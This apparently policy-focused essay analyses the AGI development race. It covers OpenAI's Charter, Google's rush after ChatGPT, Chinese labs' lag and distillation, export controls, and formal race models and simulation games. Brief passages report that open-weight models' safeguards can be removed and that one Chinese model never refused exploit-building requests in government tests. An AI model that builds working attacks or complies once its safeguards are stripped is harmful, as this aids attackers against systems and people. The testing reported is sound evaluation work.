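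In April 2026, Altman's *Our principles* set out the ideas that now guide OpenAI, and the promise is not among them. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could apply in more situations than the Charter's promise, since no rival has to be ahead, but Altman doesn't specify what would trigger the collaboration or commit OpenAI to stop competing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

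OpenAI has never announced that the clause applied to anyone, and its clearest effect may have been the opposite of the intended one. By Amodei's account, discovering that Microsoft could block a merger badly damaged his trust in Altman. He left to start a competitor the following year, but he had stayed for more than a year after the discovery, so it can't have been his only reason.

### Google after ChatGPT

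Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not release it to the public. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on it, left that year after failing to persuade the company to release it. In August 2022, Google began letting small groups try LaMDA in a restricted app.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean had told staff that Google had similar technology but had to be more careful than a start-up, because its reputation would suffer more if a chatbot gave false answers. But on 21 December, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January, the paper reported that Google planned to present more than 20 AI products during 2023 and to create a "green lane" that would push the staff who reviewed products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster. Google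 also intended to "recalibrate" the amount of risk it would accept.

On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine the next day. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, and merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April.

These dates are strong evidence that a rival's product changed Google's release decisions. They are weaker evidence that the product sped up the underlying technology's development, at least at first, because Google already had a chatbot and was deciding whether to release it.

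OpenAI may have been hurrying as well. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that its executives rushed ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022. It later said that it had chosen to use the model for safety research before releasing it, and that it didn't want to speed up AI development. If The Atlantic's sources are right, Anthropic, which was founded out of distrust of OpenAI, helped start the rush even though it held back its own model, because OpenAI couldn't be sure how long Anthropic would wait.

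### Is another careful lab worth having?

The founders' defence is that nobody can influence AGI much without developing it. OpenAI's Charter says that it must be "on the cutting edge" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". In 2018 Brockman hoped that OpenAI's example would keep other developers honest, and that governments which distrusted advice from companies would trust OpenAI's. A more technical argument is that dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that OpenAI's best safety research came from working with such models. Anthropic makes a similar case for itself and also hopes for a race to the top.

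Critics reply that every new lab leaves everyone less time, including its own safety researchers. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, made a version of this objection to Musk in January 2018. He said that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse, since Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

Simulation games offer some support for the critics. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a game in which players run governments and technology companies as they develop advanced AI. The companies usually ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally, and they rarely cooperated unless a government stepped in. Several teams often reached the most powerful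 AI at about the same time, which gives some reason to doubt the fear that led to OpenAI's creation, that a single lab would dominate. But the findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, and the game starts with four or more competitors already in place, so, like most formal models of AI races, it can't show what would happen if one of them had never entered.

The historical record can't settle the question either. Google kept LaMDA from the public for a year and a half when it had no serious competitor, so it might well have waited longer without ChatGPT. But the two engineers who left Google in frustration opened Character.AI's chatbot to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. They did so because they thought people would enjoy talking to a chatbot, not to protect the world from a dangerous leader, and investors were willing to pay for it.

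## Where do Chinese and other developers fit?

OpenAI's founders feared that Google would build AGI first. American officials and lab leaders now have a similar fear about China, and some give it as a reason not to slow down. Estimates from 2026 put Chinese developers between a couple of weeks and nine months behind the leading American labs.

### The early 2020s

At least one Chinese organisation openly said it was building AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with state backing, led by Zhu Songchun, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles. According to CSET, a technology and national security research centre at Georgetown University, BIGAI recruited about 30 top scientists who had studied at leading American and British universities. Zhu told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite",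 the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

BIGAI chose to study the brain and cognition rather than build large language models like OpenAI's and Google's. Its researchers hoped to build systems that could do a lot after learning from little data.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit lab, announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but the model used only some of them for any one input, so the comparison exaggerates its size. Baidu, the Chinese search company, trained a model with 260 billion parameters the same year. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, released its Hunyuan model in 2023.

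In 2019 Cohere started in Toronto and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, both to sell language models to organisations. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers started Mistral in Paris in 2023.

Most lists of AGI developers leave all of these out. The reason is stronger for BIGAI, which aimed to build AGI but wasn't building the kind of model that came to lead the field. Most of the others built such models without declaring AGI as their goal. That is a poor reason to exclude them, because the same lists usually include Anthropic, whose chief executive dislikes the term.

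Capability is a better reason. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 126. Mistral's first model, from September 2023, scores 111, and Yi-34B, which the Beijing company 01.AI released that November, scores 117. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 34 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as 01.AI used for Yi-34B.

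### More Chinese models, from more companies

By 2025 it was much harder to justify leaving out the Chinese companies. China's total in Stanford HAI's index had risen from three models in 2022 to 30 (31 with the one from Hong Kong), although the two counts used different selection criteria.

Alibaba, the online retailer, contributed 11 of the 2025 models, according to Stanford HAI. Only OpenAI (19) and Google (12) had more. Anthropic had seven and DeepSeek four, while Moonshot AI, Z.ai and ByteDance (TikTok's owner) had three each. Four of South Korea's five models came from the electronics group LG.

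These totals favour companies that release many models, so they are better evidence of how many capable developers China has than of how good the best ones are. After testing a Moonshot model in November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If that is right, holding back any one Chinese lab would do little to slow the country down.

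### Measuring the gap in months

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and counted back to the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better.

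The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on resampled test results, and treats an open model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) from August 2025 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) from November. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so Kimi might still count as level with Gemini. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average delay rose to six months.

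The open-weight delay is a reasonable stand-in for China's delay because Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models of 2026. The two aren't identical, since Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks on computer networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

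UK AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that open models may not repeat the latest closed models' progress on the same schedule. Two closed models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had recorded.

CAISI's estimates of overall ability rate the Chinese labs lower. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 as equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI is an American agency and might have an interest in finding an American lead, but UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, as CAISI had.

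Moonshot's Kimi K3 led to much bolder claims in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and other user interfaces. The results came from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that China had caught up, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. But the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking.

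Later estimates disagree just as much. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3 per cent behind the best American one on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). The gap had been 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. The same month, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate that open models were six to seven months behind at hacking. In November, Ahmed suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the overall gap could reach nine months.

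Nobody can read a steady trend from all this. Bloomberg's gap shrank during 2026 while Epoch AI's average delay grew by a month.

### How a near tie and a six-month lag can both be true

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. Epoch AI found that open models were 8 points behind on the ECI in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Eight points is also about 5 per cent of GPT-5.5's score of 158, but that percentage means little because the index has no natural zero. Lynch (2026) claims in *Inside the AI Index* that the top American model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. That figure needs the same caution, and Lynch doesn't say which score it refers to.

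The choice of test matters even more, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three American models show. All the scores are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths competition problems (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
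| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Turning a software flaw into an attack (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench, although anyone who looked only at the first two rows would conclude that China had caught up. Every model gets close to full marks on the maths problems, so that test can no longer separate them.

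CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train their models on its questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests more widely and estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting could make those models look worse than they are. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results.

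Comparisons also depend on which American models they include. CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. Epoch AI can rank only models with enough public results, and American labs sometimes hold back their best models. Its estimate of a four-month gap may therefore be too low.

Comparing only the best models can also understate how far Chinese developers trail. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came sixth on LiveBench in September, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

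### Who is close now

Four Chinese companies have the best-documented claims to be near the frontier.

| Developer | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, but well behind the best models at hacking |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (April 2026) | About eight months behind overall |
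| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max, preview (April 2026) | ECI score of 150, the same as GPT-5, from August 2025 |

ByteDance and Tencent have the money and engineers to join them. All of these companies face a difficult market. China has more than 1,100 large language models, and Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Some of the Chinese companies may drop out, as Inflection and Adept did in the United States.

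A 2026 count of AGI developers that leaves out China includes the leaders but omits their closest followers. Adding the four Chinese companies to the five American labs with the most compute brings the total to nine. Most of the Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to use.

Because some developers release their models' weights, the number of developers is a poor guide to how many people have access to advanced AI. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, monitor who uses them or stop users from removing the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in CAISI's ten tests of building a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. According to UK AISI, the gap between closed and open models gives defenders a few months to fix weaknesses before similar hacking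 ability becomes available without the same controls.

### Export controls

The American government has tried to hold Chinese developers back by restricting chip exports. It imposed broad controls in October 2022, then tightened the performance limits and added many more Chinese companies to its restricted list. In April 2025 it banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. It loosened its policy in January 2026 by approving sales of the more powerful H200, but the Chinese government told its companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry.

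The controls also cover chipmaking machines and the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that offers career advice and publishes on AI risk, reports that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. Even so, the nonprofit expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

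Chinese companies get American computing power in several ways. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are normally used for games and design and fall just under the export limits. Smugglers have moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of restricted chips. The largest source is renting, because the rules bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies use them in data centres abroad. In 2025, four engineers from Beijing flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

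The Cairo Review essay argues that export controls on chips cost American and allied companies hundreds of billions of dollars while Chinese labs kept pace, and Lea thinks the latest Chinese gains cast doubt on the controls' usefulness. But Chinese progress made with chips that the controls failed to keep out is weak evidence about what tighter controls would do. After Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

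### Would an American slowdown hand China the lead?

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. On this view, Chinese developers would carry on while American labs waited, and an authoritarian government could end up with the most powerful technology in history. Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of development so that safety work can keep up. But according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

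The usual reply is that Chinese developers depend on American ones, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made this case in Foreign Affairs in 2023, stressing the role of published research. They compared Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. The year before, a Google researcher had found that parts of the Beijing Academy of AI's long survey of large models were copied from other papers, which supported the comparison.

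That version of the reply has weakened. The leading American labs now publish much less about their methods, yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of them. China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers also rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

A stronger form of the reply is that Chinese developers depend on American models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate a better model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

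80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Chinese models would be about 13 months behind if computing power alone determined the gap, but they are about six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, attributes the difference largely to distillation, which it thinks closes about half the gap. These figures are uncertain, and 80,000 Hours' presenter openly favours slowing down if safety requires it. Those who accuse Chinese developers of copying also have commercial or political reasons to stress it.

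The length of the gap can't show how dependent the Chinese labs are. They would stay about six months behind whether they were copying each American model as it appeared or making the same progress independently after a later start. The gap would differ between the two cases only if the American labs slowed down.

Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind American labs, and the American labs stop for a year. If Chinese labs keep up their present speed, they catch up after six months and finish the year six months ahead. If they slow to half speed after catching up, because they have nothing better left to copy, they finish three months ahead. Dependence on American models would therefore reduce the lead Chinese labs gain from a long pause, but not eliminate it. If the pause were shorter than six months, American labs would stay ahead in both cases. If American labs halved their speed instead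 of stopping, Chinese labs would need a full year to catch up.

The American government could change these numbers by restricting rented chips and distillation while slowing American labs. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible for this reason. But some people who talk most about the race favor looser restrictions. Sacks worked to loosen those on Nvidia's foreign sales, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell more chips to China. Selling chips to a competitor shortens the lead they say is at risk, though their commercial interests don't make their argument about the race wrong.

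Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that any lead would be large enough to satisfy Washington. When she asked people there how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that they worry about Chinese advantages that matter little over the length of a pause. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Chinese researchers also aren't leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025.

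The argument also assumes that China would refuse to slow down. The Cairo Review essay contends that the export controls make refusal more likely because they block the safety cooperation that any joint limit would need. Its author attended a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025 where China presented its own network of AI safety institutes. Chinese researchers were working on how to test models, which is some evidence of shared concern, but testing models is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop building them.

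## Would fewer developers make the race safer?

An American lab that slowed down would have to worry about American rivals as well as Chinese ones. With fewer rivals, it might feel less pressure to hurry. Mathematical models of AI races mostly support this, although the reward for finishing first matters at least as much in these models as the number of competitors. Combining all the developers into one would end the race between them, but it would also give a single organisation more power than any lab has now.

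### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

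µ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in capability by abandoning all its precautions. If µ is 6, doing so makes up only a sixth of that gap.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe and successful AI as no better than a disaster.

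Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know about capability. In the table, *n* is the number of teams.

| What the teams know | Safety level in equilibrium, up to a maximum of 1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | µ ÷ (*e* × *n*) |
| Only their own capability, *c* | *c* ÷ (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1) |
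| Everyone's capability | For the leading team, its lead over the second team ÷ *e* |

An example shows why teams that know nothing settle where they do. Suppose five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, with enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1. Each has a 20 per cent chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.2 more to it than losing (a 0.4 chance of success multiplied by the enmity of 0.5), so it gains 0.002. But it also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the 20 per cent of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.002. The gain and loss cancel out, so no team has a reason to change.

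With only two teams, the same calculation leads both to choose complete safety. Each team already wins half the time, so it loses more by making its own AI dangerous. Cutting its safety level by 0.01 still raises its chance of winning by only one percentage point.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to make overtaking pointless. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could pass it only by choosing a safety level below 0.2, which would leave it with less than a 20 per cent chance of success. Letting the leader win is slightly better for the second team, because it gives a 40 per cent chance of an outcome that the team values half as much as its own success.

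### When an extra team makes things worse

With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams and for five.

| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

When recklessness can make up for a lack of skill (µ = 1), five teams are more dangerous than two, no matter what the teams know. When every team's capability is public, extra teams always add risk because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. The average gap between the top two teams falls from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth of µ with five.

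Extra teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6, a team with one rival cuts its precautions only if its capability is below 1.5, which happens a quarter of the time. The more capable team always wins, so a reckless team can win only if both are below 1.5, and the chance of this is one in 16. With five teams the threshold rises to 3, so each team has an even chance of cutting its precautions. But a reckless team can win only if all five are below the threshold, and the chance of this is one in 32.

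This exception matters little, because at an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two only once µ passes about 3.8, when the risk has already fallen to about 5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that splitting teams would help only in very specific situations, and that persuading groups to merge would usually be more useful.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In this model, teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Once teams learn their own, the weak ones cut their precautions to catch up. This brings the teams' scores closer together, so a team can overtake more rivals with a small further cut, and strong teams become less careful too.

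As the table shows, a race in which every team's capability is public is safer than a private one at µ = 1, but about four times as dangerous at µ = 6 with two teams. At µ = 6, a private race goes wrong only if every team is weak. It is much more likely that the second team is close to the leader, which is enough for a public race to go wrong.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real researchers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The leading labs of 2026 compare their models on public tests, although they hold some models back. They are therefore closer to the public race, in which teams know one another's capabilities and every extra team adds risk.

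Secrecy doesn't necessarily make the race safer, since teams that hide their progress find it harder to trust one another and reach agreements. In 2026, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied a different race, in which two firms decide how quickly to advance under a shared risk of disaster. According to Gan's summary of their work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

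Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams when they know nothing about capability, because the risk then depends on the two multiplied together. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as safe as two with an enmity of 0.5. Founders who start a lab because they distrust the leader therefore probably make the race more dangerous, both by adding a team and by increasing enmity. Google's investment in Anthropic may reduce enmity, since Google profits if Anthropic does well.

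The model leaves out a lot. Each team makes only one choice before the race ends, so it can't respond to a warning or a small accident. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although a real lab slightly behind the leader could build something nearly as dangerous.

### A model of three labs

In a November 2026 paper, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a catastrophe can start at any lab and would destroy the value of every lab. The paper covers the period from when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers until it surpasses human scientists in every field.

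Each of the three labs decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Five per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide. Safety knowledge also grows with time, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each new level of capability, but it spends longer running models that may already be dangerous.

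The labs compete for commercial leadership, but each also has a business that keeps its value whoever wins. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove for a lab to accept it. The paper measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when small. If one rule set the pace for all three labs, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 per cent, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A lab deciding alone requires 8.3 per cent. Slowing down alone removes only a third as much danger as all three labs slowing together, which raises the required reduction from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent. The risk of losing the prize accounts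 for the remaining 7.5 per cent.

These are the results for different numbers of labs and different rules:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
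| Three labs under one rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing one of three labs lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. Keeping all three but awarding the prize by lottery, so that labs gain nothing from speed, lowers it by 63 points. On these figures, a government should change what a lab gains by arriving first rather than merge two labs, if it can do either.

Restraint by one lab alone helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the pace that rule sets, the other two cut research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent.

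### More labs, slower labs, more danger

In the table, Gan assumes that adding labs doesn't increase the total danger at any given research share, so five labs together are exactly as hazardous as three. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each new lab adds as much danger as each of the original three.

In that case, each lab's research share can fall as more labs join. A month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points among three equal labs, but by only about 1.2 points among five, because each lab starts with a smaller chance. Each lab therefore gains less from speed, and the reduction in danger that would persuade it to wait another month falls from 8.3 per cent with three labs to 7.5 per cent with five.

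The total risk still rises, because there are five dangerous projects instead of three and each is only a little slower. This happened in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, but the paper doesn't prove that it always happens.

This model also assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power. Real labs compete for a limited supply of chips, and two labs that merged could combine theirs. Gan cites another 2026 model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which the labs share a fixed pool of resources. In that model, a more fragmented industry still devotes more of the pool to speed, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on new labs bringing new chips.

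Gan's most surprising result is that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published every capability discovery immediately, because none could get ahead. This is consistent with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because Armstrong and colleagues studied teams that know how strong their rivals are but can't use their rivals' technology. In practice, a lab could delay publication or keep its best work secret, and either would bring back part of the race. Foreign developers could also use whatever the labs published, which the model doesn't include.

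### What would safety audits change?

Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. It provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan argues that such audits can make AI safer without slowing the race, because a lab would still gain as much from hurrying.

If auditors persuaded every lab to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would use all the rest for capability research, 75 per cent instead of 50. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. If a common rule also set the labs' pace, the same share for safety would reduce the probability to about 4 per cent.

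Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If the research produced 25 per cent more knowledge and the labs kept their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent. But the labs respond to the lower danger by speeding up, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between a quarter and a third of the gain in safety. The calculation doesn't cover how well auditors would detect problems, which would matter a lot in practice.

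### A calibrated model is not an observation

None of these figures come from observing real labs. The 18 months and the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the value of a head start that produces this result. The model therefore shows how strong the competition for the prize would have to be for labs to race this hard, but not whether they do.

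The size of the effects depends heavily on the assumed danger. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, the difference between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. In surveys cited in the paper, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10 per cent, although the surveys didn't cover a race at full speed. If the assumed probability is below about 12 per cent, labs would spend more than half their compute on capability research even without a prize, so the original calibration no longer works.

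The direction of the results is more reliable than their size. Racing is faster than the common pace in every case the paper reports, and it would be hard to build a model in which labs that compete for a prize and share the danger don't hurry. But we can't learn from equations whether a real chief executive thinks about danger this way.

### What happened when people played the race

*Intelligence Rising*, the simulation game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, uses human players instead of equations. In its first structured version, two teams played governments and two played technology companies. Each turn represents two years. Each team can take two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or hacking a rival, and decides what its researchers will work on. It can keep either choice secret. A team that deploys the most powerful AI at the end rolls dice to determine whether the system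 is safe.

In almost every game, the facilitators asked the team about to deploy whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever did, even though many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to. In the few games where the players agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, the facilitators asked each side privately whether it was keeping its word, and usually at least one wasn't.

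Being close behind could be as dangerous as being in front. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked, usually by hacking or military force, to stop the leader from deploying. In about a third of the more recent games, China used force against Taiwan because of its chip factories.

The games went better when governments cooperated early or when players paused before reaching the most powerful systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that nationalising the companies, particularly alongside an international agreement, gave players their best chance of coordinating. Few games went this way, and secret cheating could still wreck the agreement.

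These results suggest that a small field can still race, though the researchers didn't compare games with different numbers of companies.

The game's design also encouraged racing. The designers made the companies advance quickly unless the governments intervened early, and they set a faster pace of progress than they expected in reality. The facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened when players tried something unexpected, and later wrote the study. They had record forms to back up their recollections for only 17 of the 43 games.

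The players differed from typical decision-makers. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk, and most other groups heard of the game by word of mouth. The players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America, so those playing "China" were showing how they imagined Chinese leaders would act. They also faced no real consequences when a dice roll went badly, which may have made them more willing to take risks.

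The game is useful for finding ways a plan could fail. An agreement that well-informed volunteers can break in an afternoon probably needs stronger verification. But the number of games that ended badly is almost no evidence of how likely a bad outcome is in the real world.

### Would a monopoly be safer?

If two developers are safer than five, one might seem safest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lone team wins whatever precautions it takes, so it has no reason to cut them. In Gan's model, a lone lab can't lose the prize to a rival, so it would accept a month's delay on the same terms as labs under a common rule.

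Vipra and Korinek accept that a responsible monopolist could be preferable to breakneck competition. It could develop AI more slowly, giving society time to understand and regulate it. Monopolists also tend to sell less and charge more. Economists usually count this as a harm, but it could be an advantage if wide use of the product endangers people who didn't buy it.

Their main counter-argument is that a monopolist might develop AI faster. It would keep profits that competition would otherwise have eliminated, and it could use its buying power to secure more of the available chips and researchers. It would also have more money to lobby against safety rules. Neither race model includes these effects. In Gan's model, for example, the last remaining lab has no more computing power than it had when there were three.

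A monopoly would also make mistakes harder to contain. If businesses throughout the economy relied on the same model, one fault could affect all of them at once, and they would have no rival product to switch to.

The argument also depends on the monopolist being and staying responsible. Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that if the market leaders' safety promises were credible, it would be prudent to let them keep their lead. OpenAI was the leader at the time, and its guiding principles no longer include its promise to stop competing. A policy of protecting the leader would have removed the competitors that customers and researchers could turn to when they lost confidence in OpenAI.

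Vipra and Korinek want governments to keep the market open to newcomers and to regulate the leading developers much like electricity or water companies. They don't recommend creating a monopoly.

### One Western project

Some advocates of centralisation want a single project for the United States and its allies, closely tied to the American government. Forethought, a research organisation, examines how this would affect racing, information security and the concentration of power in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It calls the paper a rough note and considers the overall effect very uncertain, but its best guess is that one project would do more harm than good.

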